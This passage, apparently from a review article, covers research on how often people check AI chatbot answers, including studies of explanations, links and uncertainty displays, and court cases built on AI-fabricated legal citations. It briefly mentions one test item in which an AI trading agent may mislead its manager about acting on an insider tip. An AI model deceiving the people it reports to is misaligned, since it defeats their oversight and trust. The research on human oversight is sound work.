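Another version could let people choose whether to open the chatbot. If fewer people opened it for the medicine than for the cake, but those who did believed it just as readily, higher stakes would have led to more avoidance without more checking. Recording only how many people ended up with the wrong dose would not distinguish avoidance from checking.

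## Features of an answer that encourage or discourage checking

A chatbot's designers control what an answer looks like, but not what a user has at stake. Under the cost-benefit model, people check when an error seems likely enough and easy enough to find, and the look of an answer can affect both. A link makes it quicker to reach a second source, while a convincing explanation makes an error seem less likely, even if the answer is wrong.

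### Explanations and links

Chatbots usually add an explanation to their answers, which here means a few sentences of supporting detail, and many add links to websites. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of each in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from an invented chatbot, Theta. Participants didn't know that Theta was wrong half the time. They could open its links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

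| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence after a wrong answer (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Had a follow-up question after a wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But when Theta gave both an explanation and links, agreement with wrong answers was 76.9%, about the same as when it gave an answer alone. Chatbots that supply links usually explain their answers too, so links may do less to keep users from accepting wrong answers than the results for links alone suggest.

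Explanations and links also made people more confident after reading a wrong answer and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. One participant wrote that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete", and an explanation can remove that feeling without making the answer more accurate.

Averaged over right and wrong replies, participants answered 44.5% of the questions correctly with bare answers and 52.6% with links alone, both close to guessing. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which probably also explains why participants agreed with bare answers more often when those answers were wrong.

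An explanation can expose an error if it contradicts the answer, as three of the twelve wrong explanations did. Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants could have used these explanations to refute the answers, but they still agreed with the answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

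### Who opens the links

Participants opened at least one link for 22% to 28% of the answers that included links. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one and 45 always did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't and 19.5% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to open links, so reading the linked pages may not explain the whole difference. Most people who opened a link still got the question wrong, although the researchers had found the pages relevant and mostly accurate.

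Few people opened the links, so *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that the benefit may have come more from the linked sources' credibility than from their content. That could explain why people agreed with more right answers, but it doesn't easily explain why they agreed with fewer wrong ones, since a credible-looking link should make a wrong answer more convincing.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports similarly low rates for several commercial chatbots. ChatGPT's users were the most active, but they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

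Clicks on a chatbot's links don't capture all checking, however. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot that supplied links, and a button that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. For all six questions, 82 people visited ordinary web pages, while 63 never visited any. Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages visited came from the chatbot's links. Kim and colleagues' participants may have used the links more because they had no other permitted way to check.

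Whether people looked beyond the chatbot depended mostly on the person. Those who trusted chatbots more visited fewer ordinary websites. People were more likely to visit one if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but no more likely when the chatbot was wrong.

Visiting more websites did not predict better answers either. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. One question was which non-primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages name Asian elephants, which did so in a later, better-known study. Someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer, "Asian elephants", could easily find a page that confirmed it.

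People who agreed to install tracking software may also check more or less than others. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that much of the research on links uses general-knowledge questions rather than the personal ones people bring to chatbots.

### Passages from the source or an explanation by AI

A reader who follows a link still has to find the relevant part of the page. A system can save the reader that work by showing the relevant passages beside the answer, or by having an AI explain how the source supports the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods.

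The 162 participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted details, such as where a study took place or what it found, from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw only an AI-written explanation. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on the other figures and the share of wrong answers.

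| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The groups did not differ reliably in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People shown explanations accepted nearly every right answer but missed more than half of the wrong ones. People shown passages caught most of the wrong answers but rejected more right ones, which is underreliance.

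The best kind of help therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm a missed error would do. If 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, those given explanations would judge about 95% of answers correctly, and those given the full article about 90%. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also be right 95% of the time. For a medical database in which one wrong entry could do serious harm, the share of errors caught matters more than overall accuracy.

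For short facts, such as a location, the kind of help people had made no reliable difference to their accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with explanations accepted more answers and were less accurate than people with the full article, while people with passages accepted fewer answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that the three paragraphs this last group saw sometimes didn't contain everything needed to confirm a long answer, and that people rejected what they couldn't confirm.

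The experiment may exaggerate the harm of explanations, because the researchers instructed the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The AI sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it seemed correct. They had no access to the article, so they could compare the answer only with another AI's explanation of it. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the supporting material, so participants weren't skipping the explanations.

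Showing an AI's reasoning steps has similar problems. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer) and summaries of them made wrong answers harder to detect for participants, who could not look anything up. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in step-by-step reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed.

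Explanations seem to encourage checking more when readers can take them in at a glance. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data analysis chatbot that linked each claim to the steps and results behind it, shown in a floating window. People rated wrong claims as less accurate when they had these links than when they had the program code or no explanation. The code also recorded the analysis, but it was probably harder to read. Similarly, in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a highlighted route reduced overreliance more than written directions did.

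### AI search against ordinary search

People using an ordinary search engine have to open pages or read excerpts to get an answer, so they see sources as they search. With AI search, looking at a source is an extra step after they have an answer.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people which car in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others an AI tool that answered in sentences without links. The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI often gave the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down.

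On the first four pairs, people with AI search chose correctly 95% of the time and those with ordinary search 92%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the last pair, 47% of people with AI search chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with ordinary search. People with AI search took an average of 1.6 minutes per pair, and those with ordinary search took 3.4.

Of the 51 people with AI search, 27 got a wrong answer about the last pair of cars, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got accurate information and chose correctly. None of the 27 asked again about a particular car or measurement. Most of those who were misled after a single query had pasted in the whole question, while all 11 people who entered four or more queries got accurate replies. Breaking up the question may have helped by getting better answers from the AI, without anyone suspecting an error.

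The two groups rated their tools as about equally reliable, which suggests that those misled by the AI hadn't noticed. The experiment used GPT-3.5 in spring 2023, when it had no access to the web. Current AI search tools retrieve pages and show links, so the 47% is a poor guide to how often these tools mislead people. But many users will still read only the answer, as the evidence on links shows.

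### Marking the doubtful parts

Unlike a general warning that AI makes mistakes, an uncertainty display can show readers where an error is more likely. In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people use an AI tool to compare three pairs of cars. One group saw measurements colored red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. A second group saw only the red highlighting, and a third saw plain text.

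On the last pair, where the AI tended to be wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colors and 53% of those who saw only red. The colors worked by prompting people to ask again. Among those who began by asking for a full comparison, 15 of 31 people with colors asked a useful follow-up question on this pair, compared with 5 of 24 on the previous pair, where the AI was generally right. With plain text, 2 of 19 asked one on either pair.

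The researchers made the errors unusually easy to catch. They gave the model correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair, so its errors tended to appear in red, and asking again produced the right number. Outside the experiment, a model can assign a high probability to a false answer and may repeat it when asked again.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested uncertainty displays under harder conditions. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them. They could open its links or search Google on the same screen. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it in different amounts of detail:

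- A single bar showed the uncertainty of the whole answer.
- A diagram divided the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score.
- Red shading marked uncertain words, and darker shades meant more uncertainty.

The diagram led people to check less. They opened links for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". The size of the drop in link-clicking is unclear because another analysis in the paper reports rates for this group of 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which are both too low to average to 31.8%.

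Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. But its scores came from the same AI as the answer, so reading them is not an independent check, and such scores are often overconfident when the answer is wrong. People who saw the diagram did not agree with the AI more often and were less confident in their own answers, so they did not simply defer to the AI.

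Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%. People who saw the diagram checked less but were about as accurate as those who didn't see it, perhaps because a quick search seldom settled such difficult questions.

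Red marks helped people choosing cars but not people answering medical questions. The car tool marked only the few numbers that decided the answer, while the medical display shaded uncertain words of any kind. In the car experiment, the marks also coincided with errors, and people could resolve their doubts with one more query. The three medical displays differed in layout as well as in how finely they divided the uncertainty, so the diagram's effect may come from its layout.

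### Friendly, personal and polished answers

Some features of an answer give the reader no new evidence but may still affect whether she accepts it. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a cheerful offer to discuss the subject further.

The warm tone did not change how often people visited other sources, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that when people found conflicting information, the warm tone made them more inclined to accept the chatbot's answer.

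The evidence for this is modest. The effect on right answers was about as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more agreeable in general. Warmth also didn't reliably make people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

A chatbot can also seem attentive by asking what the user wants before it answers. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying and installing a smart lock. A list of requirements stayed on the screen during each task. Each participant received three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering.

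People who had answered these questions reviewed each reply for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the flawed replies unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They also opened sources for fewer replies (37% against 46%), but that difference could be due to chance.

People whom the assistant had asked about their preferences accepted more replies, which was partly reasonable. The assistant followed the preferences they had expressed but guessed those of the people it hadn't asked, who therefore had more reason to request changes. That doesn't explain why people overlooked errors close to the subject of a question. For example, someone might say that she wanted to install the lock herself and receive a plan that respected this but broke her one-week deadline. People pointed out 23% of such errors, compared with 37% of errors in parts of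 the reply that no question had addressed. Checking the reply against the list took little effort, so the questions probably made people less inclined to check rather than less able to.

Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced a document, code, an app or something similar. Users gave more direction in these conversations. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points), question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points) or identify missing context (5.2 points).

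Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as finished. It also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and that users may test code or show a draft to a colleague outside the conversation. The logs would not record those checks, just as counting clicks on Theta-style links misses people who open a search engine. To find out whether polish itself reduces checking, researchers would have to give people the same content in a rough and a polished form.

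### Features that differ when the answer is wrong

A feature of an answer makes errors easier to find if it looks different when the answer is wrong. If an AI says a study took place in Canada, a passage from the article that places it in Scotland exposes the error. A linked page with a different figure from the one in the answer also exposes an error, as does an explanation whose numbers contradict its conclusion. The reader doesn't need to know the answer beforehand, but she has to look at the evidence and notice the conflict. Passages take less effort to check than links because she can read them without leaving the answer.

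A consistent explanation, a friendly greeting, a neat layout and questions about the user's preferences can accompany a false answer as easily as a true one. They make an answer feel complete but give the reader no way to test it. Uncertainty displays can encourage or discourage checking, depending on how well the model's uncertainty matches its errors. For example, a system that colors confident statements green will do the same for a fabricated claim if the model is confident in it.

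## How often people find the error when they look

In most of the experiments below, people's only task was to judge whether something was correct, safe or honest, so few can have accepted a wrong answer just because they didn't think to question it. They still missed many errors, and AI help often made them miss more.

### An average that hides a loss

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people recruited online. The judgments covered 3,957 questions with known answers, drawn from eight datasets. Participants judged, for instance, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and which statements about a culture were true.

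Three people answered each question alone, three others answered it with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another three with help from Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short argument for each. Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

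Groups with a model's help did worse than unaided groups on the questions that model got wrong when it answered by itself. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time and groups with its help 20.6%. On those Gemini got wrong, the figures were 36.2% and 21.8%. Across all questions, the help seems to have changed little. Unaided groups got 62.5% right, compared with 61.7% for groups with Sonnet's help and 64.5% for groups with Gemini's.

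The table converts these percentages into correct answers per 1,000 questions.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's help | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| With Gemini's help | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

With Sonnet's help, people gained 48 correct answers where the model was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, so the total barely changed. With a more accurate model, the loss would be even harder to see in the total. If Sonnet were right 95% of the time and its help had the same effects, people's overall accuracy would rise by about six percentage points, even though, on the questions Sonnet got wrong, they would give only a little over half as many correct answers as they would without its help.

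The researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies and did not establish random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The models' own answers also didn't always match the help people saw. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping. On one of these, a set of factual questions, Sonnet's help lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. On questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

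People also overlooked correct answers that were on the screen. On the questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, since these were yes-or-no questions. Participants couldn't see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so either its arguments persuaded them or they would have made the same mistake on their own.

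Some people followed wrong advice despite their doubts. In one case, an AI trading agent told its manager that it had considered an insider tip when deciding to buy shares. Three people working alone correctly judged that the message was not deceptive, and were 75%, 75% and 50% confident. Three people who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, as Sonnet did, but were only 50%, 25% and 50% confident.

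Someone who picked the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided group had it would have been right 78.0% of the time, so people knew things that Sonnet did not. But it is hard to tell which of them to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups in which software made this choice using measures such as confidence. On average, even the best rule for each setup did 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two sources.

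### Telling errors apart and being ready to object

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that determine how many errors a reader catches. One is her ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. The other is her general readiness to say "wrong". Let H be the share of wrong answers that she calls wrong, and F the share of right answers that she calls wrong. Then

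d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1). Her ability is d′, which is zero if she objects to right and wrong answers equally often. The criterion, c, measures her readiness to object, and a lower value means that she objects more readily.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

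| Reader | d′ | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1 | 16 of 100 | 20 of 900 |
| Cautious | 1 | 50 of 100 | 143 of 900 |
| Suspicious | 1 | 84 of 100 | 450 of 900 |
| Cautious and more able | 2 | 84 of 100 | 143 of 900 |

The first three readers are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the trusting reader becomes suspicious, she catches 68 more errors but rejects 430 more right answers, so she goes from overreliance to underreliance. The reader with more ability catches as many errors as the suspicious one but rejects less than a third as many right answers. The detection function in the cost-benefit model includes only the errors caught, so it has the same value for both of these readers.

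How suspicious a reader should be depends on the stakes. If missing an error and rejecting a right answer are equally bad, the first three readers would all do better to accept everything. That would leave 100 mistakes, while the trusting reader makes 104 and the suspicious one 466. But if missing an error does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, the suspicious reader does best of the three. Higher stakes can therefore justify more suspicion, but they don't by themselves make anyone better at recognizing errors, which takes knowledge, evidence or well-directed effort.

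A general warning that AI makes mistakes has the same limitation. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out that someone can know that models hallucinate and still miss a hallucination in her own work when she is in a hurry. Their paper, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, uses signal detection to design tests of how well job candidates work with AI.

People can also be too suspicious of AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and hotel reviews. People and the AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong.

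When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected 80% of its wrong advice but also 66% of its right advice. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, of only about 0.4. The AI was right in about 62 of every 100 disagreements. By a rough calculation, people's final answers were right in about 52, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI too little and were poor at telling its good advice from its bad. The AI tools in these datasets mostly gave a verdict or a probability, not a written answer, which may be why people resisted them more than they tend to resist chatbots.

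### Evidence with and without a verdict

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which a bonus did not reduce overreliance, also compared nine forms of AI help. Each group of raters saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output, and all groups judged the same 280 sentences, on which the AI was least confident. The table shows how often raters were right with no help and with two of these forms. Raters who disagreed with the AI's verdict are counted as saying "wrong", even if they could not see the verdict. The values of d′ and c were calculated from the published results.

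| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | just over 40% (estimate) | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about as good as raters with no help at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones, but they were much less ready to disagree with it. Seeing only the search results and quotations helped raters tell right verdicts from wrong ones, perhaps because the AI could find accurate quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Similarly, in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, passages from the source helped people catch more wrong answers than AI explanations did.

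Showing raters the AI's verdict with a confidence score also led them to accept more of the AI's errors, even without the AI's reasoning. Showing the verdict alone seemed to do the same, but that effect could be due to chance. Showing search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

One group saw a debate in which the AI argued both for and against the sentence's accuracy. These raters didn't accept more of the AI's errors, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. The debate was twice as long as the next longest form of help, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped reading it.

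The benefit of quotations may not last. Of the nine forms of help, only search results with quotations reliably raised overall accuracy, and with nine comparisons, one such result could be luck. The researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who had gained practice by then. Their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a reliable difference. Seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

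### Researching an answer after seeing it

The fact-checkers had about four minutes per sentence, so they might have caught more errors with more time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people about 20 minutes to research each question. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated how likely each was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated again. Finally, they researched the question online, without AI, and estimated a third time.

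After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the study, which paid a $15 bonus for most correct answers. Over the whole process, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But they ended up right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had copied GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time.

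Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains true statements. Someone who looks up a statute mentioned in a legal answer may find that it exists and covers the right subject, and become more confident in a conclusion that the statute doesn't support.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the questions were also hard for nonexperts, who could have misunderstood what they found even without seeing GPT-4's answer first. Ten other people who researched the questions without an AI answer were right 73% of the time on average. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the answer first did any harm.

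Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The list did not improve their accuracy, and in the first wave they did slightly worse than people without it (72% against 74%). Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a nonexpert in a useful direction.

An earlier experiment in the same paper was designed to weaken people's first impression. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, which had answered three of the four correctly beforehand. Half first read arguments the chatbot had written for both possible answers. They did better than the others on the question the chatbot had gotten wrong, but were not clearly more accurate overall. They also moved less toward the chatbot's answers in general, so they may have done better on that question partly because they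 were more willing to disagree.

Of the 192 participants, 72 correctly answered the question the chatbot had gotten wrong. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. This kind of checking works only if the chatbot contradicts itself or reveals something useful. Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail against a model whose mistaken claims are consistent with each other.

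## Invented citations in court filings

Checking whether a court case exists is much easier than researching a question about surgery or contract law. A published decision has a citation, a short reference with names, numbers and a year, which anyone can look up on a free website. Lawyers also have strong reasons to check, because they have an explicit duty to do so and could lose money, a client or their career over a false citation. If high stakes and an easy check were enough to make people careful, lawyers would hardly ever cite a case that an AI had invented.

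Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that by November 2026, courts around the world had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. Most concerned people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involved lawyers.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

In the first widely known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had filed it too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for court decisions that would help his client, and it invented several. Schwartz could not practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the submission citing them and filed it on 1 March 2023.

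*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how little the two men had checked. LoDuca testified that he read the document "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and did not look up any of the cases. Schwartz looked up one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but he did not tell the court at the time. It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one. He recalled thinking, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed," and said he "just never thought it could be made up."

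Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their document to Schwartz without reading it. When Castel ordered copies of the decisions, LoDuca and Schwartz submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. A careful reader could have noticed that something was wrong. Castel called the legal analysis in the *Varghese* excerpt "gibberish", and the excerpt starts as a claim over one man's death but turns into a complaint by another man who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight.

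The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they also had to write to their client and to the judges named on the invented decisions. Castel penalized them for acting in bad faith, and wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had told the truth soon after Avianca raised the problem. A lawyer who made the same mistake but admitted it at once might have lost much less.

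### Counting the cases

The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that news of the case would warn other lawyers off. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called that assumption naive. A month before he wrote that, Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had started his database of such decisions. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 1,455 in May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

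The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. It could also be because lawyers are checking more or because judges have stopped remarking on invented citations, so the fall does not show that people have become more careful.

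The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out errors that no court noticed, and Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more". It also doesn't count filings that used AI and cited only real cases, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Eight hundred decisions involving lawyers would be 8% of 10,000 filings written with AI, but 0.008% of 10 million. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

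The database also can't show whether high stakes make lawyers more careful, because it leaves out lawyers who look up a case, discover that it does not exist and delete it. The cases show that some lawyers fail to check even when they have a lot to lose, but lawyers in general may still check far more often than they would with less at stake.

In February 2025, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of only two or three British cases of false citations. By early September 2026 he had counted 76 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026), and on 28 October he reached 100. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), Lee provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the other 18% mixed or unclear. He warns that these shares don't establish which group makes more errors, and that some entries are only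 suspected uses of AI.

One British case from the same autumn can't be traced to AI. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, describes a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. Her record of a decision to continue prosecuting a child accused of rape referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*, which does not exist. She later said she had meant a 2009 decision, *R v JTB*. The judges called this "unsatisfactory" but found it made no difference to the outcome, and they did not explain how the citation got into the record. People also invented cases before chatbots existed. An English barrister went to prison for 12 months after deliberately having someone else put a fake case before a court, and his regulator dealt with him in 2008.

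### What a lookup costs and what it could save

The English judge Victoria Sharp (2025) wrote in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. A court can criticize lawyers who fail to do so in public, make them pay costs, throw out the case, report them to their regulator or start proceedings for contempt, which carries up to two years in prison. It can also call in the police if the deception was deliberate.

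Under the cost-benefit rule, losses this large justify checking even for unlikely errors. Suppose a lawyer needs three minutes to look up a case and values her time at $400 an hour. Checking ten citations then costs her $200 and would reveal any case that doesn't exist. If being caught citing an invented case would cost her $5,000, she should check whenever she thinks the chance of being caught is above 4%. If it would end a career worth $1 million to her, the threshold is 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

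When the stakes are this high, the rule explains an unchecked filing only if the lawyer thought an invented case was almost impossible. Otherwise, she probably never considered whether to check.

### The reasons lawyers gave

Schwartz fits the first description. He thought that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", so he put the chance of an invented case at zero. This also explains why his failed search for *Varghese* did not alarm him. If he had thought there was a 1% chance that ChatGPT had made the case up, and expected a search to miss one real case in 100, failing to find it should have raised his estimate to about 50%. Because he started from zero, he could only conclude that the case was hard to find.

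Others accepted invented citations because they trusted the person who supplied them. In one of the two matters Sharp decided, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man. The law center that hired her did not usually check barristers' citations, and its staff said it had not occurred to them that she would rely on cases that did not exist. Even after the other side wrote that it could not find the five cases, the center's staff assumed the references contained minor mistakes. The judge who first heard the matter ordered the barrister and the center to pay £2,000 each.

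In the other matter, a solicitor whose client was claiming £89.4 million relied on research that the client had done himself, partly with AI. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge who would be reading the citations. Sharp took this as a sign that the solicitor had not realized the cases were fake, because trying to deceive that judge with a decision attributed to her was bound to fail. It also suggests that he had not read the citations closely, much as LoDuca had read only for flow. A reader can miss such an obvious error without having decided that checking wasn't worth the effort.

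Trust can build up as a document passes from one lawyer to the next. Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026) reports that the CPS cited two nonexistent cases in an extradition appeal and accepted that generative AI was the likely source. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, a junior barrister repeated the two cases in a further document, and the court did not notice them when it considered whether to allow the appeal to proceed. The barrister later questioned them, shortly before the other side did. Lee commented that later readers may assume someone has already checked a case because it has appeared more than once.

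Senior CPS managers reviewed 78 other cases handled by the lawyer responsible and found no similar problem. They judged the lawyer's work to be otherwise good, so general carelessness is not the obvious explanation.

Workload can make lawyers less willing to spend time checking citations. The trainee barrister said she had an extremely busy practice and little supervision, though her chambers disputed the lack of supervision. The law center had few staff and many cases. Schwartz and LoDuca's firm had only a limited subscription to a legal research service. But looking up a case on a free website takes three minutes, and Sharp gave little weight to a lack of paid databases. Haste may matter more because people in a hurry don't think to check than because checking takes too long.

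The trainee barrister also suggested that she might have mistaken an AI-written summary at the top of her search results for an ordinary source. Someone who makes this mistake may believe she has already done the checking. But Sharp received no evidence that the five cases came from such a summary. The barrister had denied using AI tools for her research, and Sharp thought the barrister had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it.

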